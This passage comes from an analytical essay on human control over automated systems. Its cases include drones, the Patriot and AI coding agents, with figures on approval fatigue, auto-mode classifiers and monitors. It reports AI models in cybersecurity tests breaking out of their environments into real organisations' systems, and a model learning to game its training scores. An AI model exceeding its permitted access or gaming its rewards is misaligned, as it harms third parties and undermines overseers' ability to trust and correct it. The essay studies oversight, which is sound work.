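2. Reason. The model writes out an interpretation, for instance that a slow database query is the likely cause.
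3. Choose an action. The model writes a command that would time the query.
4. Act. Ordinary software runs the command.
5. Read the result. The answer, 4.2 seconds, joins the text, and the cycle starts again.

The first four steps match Boyd's stages, and the fifth matches his feedback arrow. The machine performs all five unless a designer includes a person, usually between the third and fourth steps, where the program can hold a command until someone approves it. Like the Patriot crew, that person comes in after the machine has observed and oriented, but they can read the material the machine worked from if they have time, which the crew could not.

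Approving commands is one of five places where people can stand.

| Where the person stands | What they can change | Time they have | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | The goal, and limits on how to reach it | As long as they like | No run begins |
| Granting permissions | Which files, accounts and networks the agent can use | Mostly before the run | Existing permissions apply |
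| Approving single actions | Whether the next action happens | As long as they like, because the agent waits | The action does not happen |
| Watching sequences of actions | The direction of the run | From when a pattern becomes visible until the harm occurs | The run continues |
| Stopping a run | Everything the agent has not yet done | Until the last action that matters | The run continues |

A software agent may need a developer's approval before it acts, or it may act unless the developer watching it stops it. A developer may switch between these arrangements several times in an afternoon, so an analyst has to establish which one applied when the damage occurred.

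### A boundary made of permissions

A drone with fuel for 40 kilometres can't hit a town 60 kilometres away, even if its planners make mistakes. A software agent has no such physical limit. Its reach depends on the accounts, passwords and network connections that people have given it, and a server on another continent may be as easy to reach as a file on the developer's laptop. Its operating limits are therefore mainly permissions, which someone can widen by changing one line in a settings file, without any visible change to the agent. An analyst should test what the agent can actually reach, because the people in charge may be wrong about it.

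Agents also act far more often than most robots whose actions need a human decision, and a company can start a hundred copies of an agent in minutes. The copies all have its weaknesses, just as drones running the same software share theirs.

Agents are easier to control than weapons in two respects. They leave a written record of nearly everything they do, and people can undo most of it. Anthropic sampled almost a million actions by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Claude itself classified the actions, using only each action and its immediate context. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions an hour would still take one or two irreversible ones each hour.

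### Fifty minutes in every hour

Imagine that a person must approve each of those 200 actions and takes 15 seconds over each one:

200 × 15 seconds = 3,000 seconds = 50 minutes

One agent thus takes up 83 per cent of the person's hour, and operators in the earlier studies performed worse above 70 per cent. Nobody could look after two agents, according to the fan-out formula. Ten agents would need more than eight people working on them full-time.

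The calculation assumes that the agent still completes 200 actions an hour despite the waiting, which leaves it only 3 seconds to work on each. If it needs 18 seconds, every action takes 33 seconds with the review, and the agent completes only 109 an hour. The reviewer then works for 27 minutes, but the 18-second gaps between reviews are too short for any other job. Requiring consent for every action would therefore nearly halve the agent's output and still take up the reviewer's whole hour, so users have a strong incentive to drop the requirement.

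Now suppose that a filter examines every action and refers one in twenty, or ten an hour, to the reviewer. At a full minute each, these take only ten minutes of the hour, so the reviewer could look after four agents and stay below the 70 per cent limit. But nobody sees the other 190 actions. The only human control over them is indirect, through whoever designed the filter and chose its threshold.

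Suppose also that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that the filter flags 89 per cent of those. Each agent then attempts something dangerous every five hours on average, and one of these attempts gets past the filter about every 45 hours. Only about one flag in 56 is genuine, a problem the launcher operator would recognise, so the reviewer has to stay alert through dozens of false alarms to catch each dangerous action. If habit sets in and the reviewer stops only half of the genuine ones, the filter and the reviewer together stop about 45 per cent of dangerous actions. For the worst kinds of action, designers may do better to block the command outright than to ask a reviewer to approve it.

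### What users do with the approve button

By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval of every file change and operating system command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default safe but says it prevents people from starting a large task and walking away. Some developers switched the checks off altogether.

Anthropic's February study shows how users' habits change with experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it around ten times. The company interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

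That is plausible, but most interruptions seem to be about getting the work done. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Supervision can also be sparse. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late September 2025 and early January 2026. At 200 actions an hour, an agent takes 150 actions in a 45-minute turn.

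People were less involved in more complex tasks. Among customers who had built their own agents, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. The company can't see whether a customer reviews the finished work later, so the true figures may be higher.

By August, Anthropic had data on how users responded to permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of them, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users reviewed the requests or approved them out of habit, so the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent,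 refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The testers could refuse and had as much time as they wanted, but most would still get a 0 for understanding the situation under the scoring rule, which makes their control nominal. They had no stake in the code, which weakens the experiment, because a developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain without some loss of attention.

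The company's alternative, auto mode, sends each action through an automated classifier that blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another approach or asks the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Given the same dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The testers had caught only six of the 116 it let through, so adding a check by tired humans after the classifier would have helped very little.

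Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a programmer's commentary on the announcement, agrees that constantly asking for confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour. Willison points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through, and wants more independent verification of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. That is reasonable because Anthropic sells the product and benefits when customers leave it running. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

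Plan approval may be a better place for the person. Users rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they were evidently reading them. A plan belongs to an outer loop, comes up rarely and concerns something the user cares about. However, users may have been rejecting plans they merely disliked, and the announcement reports no test with dangerous plans.

From 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto mode, and on 22 October the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow within a week. Users can switch back, but for those who don't, this product decision means that when they say nothing, an action that previously would not have happened now goes ahead unless the classifier blocks it.

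### Touchpoints in the developers' own reports

In 2026 the companies that build these models published unusually detailed accounts of their own decisions, including bad ones. These accounts provide real examples for several stages of the lifecycle.

The first concerns how a test was set up. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers. An outside partner, Irregular, supplied the environment. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. In six test runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Staff at either company had the time and means to check the connection beforehand, but they didn't know there was a problem to find.

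The earliest of these incidents dates from April. Anthropic began looking for such incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, found all three incidents by 24 July, and notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July.

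So the evidence had been in the records for up to three months, and finding it took two days. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The six runs were among 141,006, and a random sample of one run in a hundred would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of them. Partners must now verify the configuration before every test, write limits as instructions instead of descriptions, and run a monitor that ends the exercise and alerts a person when a model goes out of bounds.

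A second touchpoint is access to a model inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff trying out a model built to work unaided for very long periods saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had not revealed. OpenAI withdrew access and restored it in limited form only after turning the failures into new tests, giving users a better view of each session, and adding a monitor that follows a whole run instead of judging each action separately.

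An invented case shows why a reviewer needs to see an agent's whole run. An agent asked to free up disk space deletes a backup at 10.05, because the original exists, and deletes the original at 10.40, because its notes still list a backup. A reviewer who saw each request alone could reasonably approve both. OpenAI's monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. If the user doesn't respond, the run stays paused, but this safeguard works only when the monitor has detected a problem. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the monitor missed some, all of which the company judged low-severity.

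Training is a third. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt shapes its later behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused this training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that many research workloads were waiting to meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the urgency to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy.

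According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), that policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level. Whoever wrote the commitment also belongs on the list, because the commitment works like the drone planner's rule for turning back, although it is easier to cancel. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, and withdrew the promise in February.

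Anthropic also intervened in training. In February it discarded three days of a training run after staff saw the model learning to game its scores. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of the tasks. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms. This is the reverse of automation bias, and an analyst who looks only for excessive trust in machines will miss it.

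The last touchpoint is release. In August OpenAI delayed Astra because of its cyber capabilities. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

| Stage | Decision and who made it | What it fixed | Last chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | OpenAI's managers set a level at which development must pause | When work stops without a fresh argument | Any revision of the policy |
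| Training | Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings | Which flawed tasks kept shaping the model | Before the next training on those tasks |
| Testing | Staff at Anthropic and Irregular started tests without checking the connection | What the models under test could reach | Start of each run, or during it if someone was watching |
| Internal use | OpenAI withdrew a model and returned it with conditions | Who could run it, and under what monitoring | Any time |
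| Release | OpenAI delayed Astra | When outsiders could use it | Release |
| Deployment | Anthropic made auto mode the default | What happens when a user is silent | Any session, by the user |

Nearly all the evidence for this table comes from the companies, which chose what to publish, so a blank row, such as a test that nobody reviewed, would not appear.

### Control as setting and getting goals

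The method so far identifies who could have changed a particular outcome. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from what people want. It defines control as the ability to choose goals that are "plausibly attainable" but not certain to come about by themselves, and to achieve them "reliably". Making the sun rise doesn't count, because it would rise anyway, and neither does winning the lottery, which nobody can do reliably without cheating.

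They call whoever sets the goals an entity, which may be a person, a company or a looser group, and whatever the entity uses to achieve them a system. Being in control then requires four things:

- The entity can set goals and change them when circumstances change.
- The system has a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Chin and colleagues derive this from cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation, and from earlier cycles that include Boyd's.
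- The system has enough capacity to deal with whatever its surroundings throw at it. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby called this requisite variety.
- The goals of the system's parts fit the goals of the whole closely enough.

The third requirement adds most to the analysis of agents. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do (the variety it has) from what it does (the variety it will exercise). The testers could refuse any command, but most approved a dangerous one, so their effective variety was much smaller than the approve and refuse buttons allowed. The paper also describes systems that can handle any single disturbance but not a thousand small ones at once, such as an office that receives 1,000 information requests in a day. Two hundred approvals an hour pose the same problem. Each approval would pass the time test because the agent waits, and the problem is visible only in the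 total, which is more than one person can handle.

The first requirement fills another gap. A developer may correctly approve every action even though the task has become pointless, perhaps because a colleague fixed the payment page an hour ago. In that case, somebody needs to change the goal.

Chin and colleagues also argue that control depends on who has it and at what level. In the July incidents, Anthropic lost control of six test runs but kept control of its testing programme, which it could halt in a day. The organisations whose systems the models entered lost something more important to them, and the two that Anthropic reached had not noticed. Unless an answer to "was it under control?" names the person and the goal, it could be true for one of these parties and false for another.

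The paper deliberately leaves "plausibly" and "reliably" undefined, on the grounds that they depend on the context and on whoever sets the goals. The bracketed figures in the NATO requirements raise the same problem. A filter that stops 89 per cent of dangerous commands may be reliable enough for a hobby website but far too unreliable for a hospital's only copy of its records. The company that sells the filter also has an interest in what counts as reliable.

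The four requirements also overlap. Chin and colleagues show that the loss of the space shuttle Challenger can be read as a failure of capacity, because a rubber seal couldn't withstand the cold, or as a conflict of goals, because NASA wanted to launch often as well as safely. Both readings are useful, but they lead to different people, so an analyst who adopts only one may leave half of those people off the list.

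The largest difference is that Chin and colleagues do not require people to control the AI system itself, provided that they can still choose their goals and reliably achieve them. Suppose nobody can stop a company's agent once it starts, but it keeps the payment page fast month after month, and the company could replace it if the company's aims changed. By their definition, the company may well be in control of that goal. But if the agent's log contained one harmful action, the test used for the drone and the Patriot would be who could have prevented that action, and perhaps nobody could have.

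## How a finished analysis can mislead

An analysis can mislead even when every row is correct, because some faults appear only when someone reads the map as a whole. For example, a reader who sees a single name at the deciding stage might blame that person for everything, while one who counts fourteen names across the map might conclude that the machine must have been under control.

### Blame for the nearest person

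*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a moral crumple zone as protecting the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident mainly on human error.

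Certification can have the same effect. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors froze and the autopilot disconnected. Under American certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. No certificate covers how the pilot and the autopilot work together, so if the problem arises there, only the pilot can appear to have failed. A map can also direct blame at the person at the deciding stage, because it usually identifies that person but lists only "the developer" or "the ministry" in earlier rows.

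The warning sign is a mismatch between who is held responsible for an outcome and who could have changed it. After the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait in 2017, killing ten sailors, the US Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) contrasts this with the NTSB's finding that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the mode the ship was using, another station could take over the steering unilaterally. According to a news report that DiNapoli quotes, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system had faced any known consequences.

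The analyst can correct the map by replacing "operator error" with a description of where the error came from. The accident investigator Jerome Lederer, whom Elish quotes, wanted categories such as errors induced by an aircraft's design, errors from ignorance and deliberate departures from good practice. Readers can trace a design-induced error to the designer's row and an error from ignorance to the instructor's. The operator in Tempe remains answerable for watching her phone, which was a deliberate departure.

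Not every accident produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had already established the fault. The technicians' only sign of a malfunction was also their patients' reports of pain. An analyst should therefore be most careful with a map drawn in the first weeks after a well-publicised accident in which the operator could see that something was wrong.

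### Many hands and no control

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 to illustrate the "problem of many hands". Elish recounts that so many programmers and executives had contributed to the machine that it was hard to see which of them were responsible. A long list of contributors can also mislead readers into thinking that so many contributions must amount to control.

Suppose a liaison officer knew a crane was working in the launcher drone's valley. The table gives scores for whether each of three people could have prevented the strike, on the same 0 to 2 scale as before.

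| Dimension | Operator | Test leader | Liaison officer | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to affect behaviour | 2: could refuse | 0: had no say after acceptance | 0: had no link to the operator | 2 |
| Understanding of the situation | 1: one camera view | 0: had never heard of the valley | 2: knew about the crane | 2 |
| Understanding of the system | 0: expected most alerts to be right | 2: knew what the accuracy figure depended on | 0: had never seen the software | 2 |
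| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

Someone who read only the last column would credit the armed force with full control. But each person scores 0, because the operator, who had the means to prevent the strike, lacked the necessary knowledge, and the people who had it could not act on it. A reviewer can detect this by trying to write a sentence that names a person, an action and a deadline: "The operator could have prevented the strike by refusing it before the minute ran out, knowing that the vehicle was a crane." If no such sentence is true, the contributions don't add up to control.

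A communication link between two of the people may close the gap. If the liaison officer could have reached the operator by radio within that minute, the operator would have refused this strike even without understanding the software. The analyst has to test the link as carefully as the people, because a message that took an hour would have arrived too late to stop the strike.

Testing people one at a time can also understate control. If a five-member board approves a system unanimously, no single member could have stopped it, because one dissent would have left the vote at four to one. But the board as a whole had control if it had the information and authority to refuse, so the analyst should score it as one body.

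### Systems that affect one another

At Project Convergence, a US military technology demonstration in 2020, the Army tested three systems that form a chain. TITAN compiles data from various sources, Prometheus recognises threats in the data and generates coordinates, and FIRESTORM matches targets with weapons. DiNapoli cites an Army legal adviser who observed that none of the three is a weapon system, so the directive on autonomous weapons does not cover them.

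Each of the three parts of such a chain could have a good map of its own. Suppose each part gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time when its input is correct, and its supervisor has accepted that rate. If no part corrects another's mistakes, the whole chain is right in only about 86 per cent of cases (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), and none of the three supervisors has approved that rate.

Systems can also seem to confirm one another. Suppose a launcher drone reports a crane as a launcher, headquarters sends a second drone, and it also reports a launcher. If each drone misidentifies 2 per cent of civilian vehicles and their mistakes are independent, both will misidentify the same vehicle once in 2,500 cases. If they run the same software and view the vehicle from a similar angle, the second will nearly always repeat the first one's mistake, and both will be wrong in close to one in 50 cases.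 An officer who treats the two reports as independent will be far too confident that the vehicle is a launcher.

Machines can interact without exchanging data. Elish describes a surprising pattern of rear-end collisions involving Google's self-driving test cars. Human drivers were blamed, but Elish suggests that the cars may have been slower or more cautious than those drivers expected. Each party might have controlled its own vehicle and still misread the other.

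Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, expects military decisions to involve many people and networked systems at once, with some systems using the outputs of others. A reviewer should therefore look for any input that comes from another machine and check that the list has a row for whoever decided to connect the two. If it doesn't, the analyst needs a joint map of both systems. The map should name someone who can disconnect them and state what each does when the other stops transmitting. Testers then have to test the systems together, because separate tests can't reveal a shared mistake.

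### Maps that go out of date

A map describes one version of a system, with one crew, in one place. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, explain why this is a particular problem with foundation models, which are trained on vast datasets and can be adapted to many tasks. Users adapt them further after release, providers update them, and some models keep learning. A fixed division of work between a person and a machine can also fail when the surroundings change, even if the software stays the same.

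An analysis done with an experienced crew may also be wrong soon after that crew leaves. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024) argues that control varies with the setting and with the competence of the people available.

A reviewer can find this fault most easily by comparing the date of each test with the dates of the latest software update, move, change of mission and change of crew. If something a row depends on has changed since the test, that row should not count until someone tests it again.

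A rule that requires reassessment after "significant" changes can miss a series of small ones. Suppose analysts must redo the map whenever an update changes the false-alarm rate by at least one percentage point. Five updates that each add 0.8 points will raise the rate from 2 to 6 per cent without triggering a reassessment. If the analysts compare each version with the last one they assessed, instead of the previous version, the second update will trigger a reassessment.

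People also have to keep up with the changes. *What it takes to control AI by design* proposes a framework built on continual human learning to match advances in machine learning. Whether that works depends on how quickly people can be retrained. If the software changes every two weeks and retraining and testing a crew takes three, the crew's training will always be out of date, and the organisation needs to slow the updates. Tsamados and colleagues also doubt that anyone can specify all the relevant conditions of a complex environment in advance. It is therefore sensible to give the whole analysis an expiry date that applies even if no listed condition has changed.

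### People cited to reassure

Bode warns that the human in the loop may have only nominal control. The label "human in the loop" makes this easy because it covers people who take part in automated decisions for many reasons. DiNapoli repeats nine roles listed by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. A person may correct errors, act as a backup in an emergency, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, carry the liability, serve as proof that something has been done, slow the process down, keep a job, or link the system to its users.

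Several of these are good reasons to involve someone, but a person who is there to carry the liability doesn't control anything by being there. The entry "human reviewer" doesn't show which role the person has. A reviewer of the map should be suspicious if it gives no purpose for a person and no record of that person ever changing an outcome. The fix is to add both. Someone who is there to catch errors needs a record of catching errors planted as a test. If the person's purpose is to explain refusals to applicants, they need to explain them well, but they shouldn't count towards control.

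An analyst also can't assume that adding a person improves decisions. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than a hundred studies, which found that combinations of people and AI performed significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. When the AI alone outperformed people, combining them made the results worse. This is strong evidence against assuming a benefit, but human reviewers may still be useful, because an average gives little weight to the rare disaster that a reviewer might prevent.

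### The case against the loop

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", for language that mentions a human to put an AI system in the best possible light. They argue that "loop" once had a definite meaning. In early diagrams of supervised robots, information flowed from sensors to a controller and instructions flowed back to the machinery, so a person in the loop could see the effect of an instruction and correct it. A person "kept in the loop" by a colleague only receives information.

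Systems that make decisions about people usually lack the return path. If a bank's software refuses a loan, for instance, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so the employee who confirmed the refusal never learns whether it was a mistake. The objection is weaker for a software agent, which reads the result of each command before choosing the next. It applies in part to the launcher drone, because the operator saw the false alerts but the planner, who could have raised the threshold, did not. An analyst can keep the word "loop" as long as the map shows who learns the result and whether they can act on it.

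DiNapoli wants the US Defense Department to stop classifying AI systems as in-the-loop or on-the-loop. The classification depends on where someone draws the loop, as with the AMRAAM missile. It sets no minimum for the person's involvement, so a sleeping operator still counts. It also draws attention away from designers and testers. These are good objections to a bare label, but an analyst who names the decision, tests each person's involvement and lists earlier choices has largely answered them. DiNapoli also objects that the loop treats the machine as central and defines people's roles in relation to it. An analysis is open to that criticism unless its list of earlier choices goes back to whoever decided to use a machine at all.

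Tsamados and colleagues criticise the supervisor's job, which includes planning a task, programming the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. When supervisors who are out of practice intervene badly, organisations tend to automate more, which leaves those supervisors with even less practice. Foundation models make the job harder because their behaviour varies, so the supervisor isn't sure what abnormal behaviour would look like. Someone who has to approve 200 actions an hour still has this problem, even though models have improved since 2024. Tsamados and colleagues add that supervision tends to put the system's performance ahead of legal and ethical concerns, which may require stopping the system altogether.

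### Do the replacements do better?

DiNapoli's alternative is meaningful human control, which generally exists if a person can still understand and shape a system's outcomes. Designers, testers, operators and supervisors can all exercise it. This standard handles interacting systems better than the loop does, because DiNapoli would apply it to software that proposes targets as well as to weapons. It also makes a crumple zone less likely. In DiNapoli's example, a commander sends a drone after a man in a blue hat, but it attacks a civilian in a yellow one. Responsibility may then lie with the people who designed and tested the drone.

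But DiNapoli also holds that less involvement in one role requires more in another, which can lead to the mistake of adding up each role's contribution. Thorough testing makes errors rarer, but the tester can't stop an error when it happens. DiNapoli accepts that controlling a system doesn't imply controlling each outcome, and describes a supervisor who can't follow every drone in a swarm but can correct the swarm when results come in. If three drones have hit the wrong vehicles by then, the supervisor may be able to prevent a fourth mistake but could not have prevented the first three.

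DiNapoli also defends the vagueness of the standard by comparing it to the "reasonable person" in tort law. Courts have worked out what that phrase means over many cases, but they will seldom review secret military software. "Meaningful" could therefore give people the same empty reassurance as "in the loop".

Tsamados and colleagues prefer human–machine teaming, in which people and machines share an understanding of the task, tell each other about problems and change roles as circumstances change. This suits a changing environment better than a fixed division of work. It also makes it harder to map where people have control, because who could have stopped an action at 10.40 depends on who had which role at that moment, so the team would need a log of every handover. Tsamados and colleagues concede that research on teaming concentrates more on performance than on control, and that shared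 understanding is probably the hardest requirement to meet with foundation models.

Bode calls the result of such arrangements distributed agency, meaning that the capacity to decide and act arises from the interaction between people and machines. Bode suggests that armed forces place their working practices on a spectrum from human to machine agency and track how they shift. Regular tracking would help show when a map is out of date. But a position on the spectrum doesn't identify anyone who could have prevented a strike, and Bode acknowledges that international law requires people who can be held responsible. The spectrum can therefore only supplement the test of each person.

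*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes a model of command that combines people and AI, with transparent outputs and logs that investigators can audit. Although the model is meant to replace the "human-in-the-loop" label, it includes "mandatory human-in-the-loop checkpoints" at set thresholds of escalation. Annett and Giordano insist that human involvement be active and informed, but they allow people to exercise it either at the point of decision or through authority over the design. A designer's work could therefore count as control over an attack that nobody could stop.

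Wilson and colleagues propose describing each combination of people and machines by several features, such as who takes part, how their tasks and information overlap, and how control is divided. This makes it harder to reassure people just by mentioning a human, because no single phrase describes the arrangement. But their proposal is mainly a research programme. It sets no minimum requirement, and a buyer would struggle to write it into a contract.

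### When a label becomes a standard

Defenders of decision cycles and lifecycles can reply that these frameworks are meant for finding problems, not certifying systems. They can say that a name beside "decide" should lead analysts to check whether that person controls the decision. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute supports this reply by pointing out that meaningful human control is a relation between people, technology and context, which makes it much harder to detect than a banned chemical in a weapon. An armed land robot might be under control on an open battlefield but not in a city, and inspecting the machine would not reveal the difference.

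The reply works well when engineers draw a map to improve their own system. It fails when a label has legal consequences, because an organisation can then qualify for the label without applying the test. The EU's data protection regulation gives people additional rights over decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a company has an incentive to add a human reviewer. Wilson and colleagues see a similar incentive in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. A reviewer who confirms 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, yet the label "human in the loop" applies equally to that reviewer and to one who examines each case carefully. Britain's data protection regulator insists that human input be meaningful, which partly addresses the problem if someone checks that it is.

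Military rules use the labels too. According to a Pentagon press release that DiNapoli quotes, the rules of engagement for small drones still required a human in the loop in 2021. DiNapoli, however, finds the concept nowhere in the department's policy. Such a rule may guarantee little. An operator authorises fire from C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, but a former operator said the time available approaches the limits of human reaction.

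The choice between the words "control" and "oversight" also matters. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) reports a distinction between control, which includes the capacity to start, constrain or stop an action, and oversight, which relies on observation and may or may not lead to intervention. A buyer who asks only for "human oversight" may get a person who can observe the system but not intervene.

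A contract can avoid much of this by specifying a test. It could require trained operators to reject at least 18 of 20 planted errors in the time they would have in service, and require the supplier to repeat the test after every update. Since a supplier could coach its operators on known errors, the buyer should choose the errors and keep them secret. Legislators can also require a test, though they would probably leave the figures to a regulator who knows the system.

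### Reviewing somebody else's map

A reviewer who receives a finished map can start with these questions:

1. Which decision, software version, place, mission and crew does it cover, and has any of them changed since?
2. Who would take the blame tomorrow, and what was that person's lowest score?
3. Which person or body had the means, the knowledge and the time together?
4. Which inputs come from other machines, and who can disconnect them?
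5. What is each person there to do, and what record shows that they do it?
6. Who learns the result of the decision, and can they change the next one?
7. Which law, contract or public statement relies on the map, and does it specify a test or only a label?
8. Do the people on the map agree with it? The reviewer should pick at least two of them, including the operator, and ask what they could have changed.
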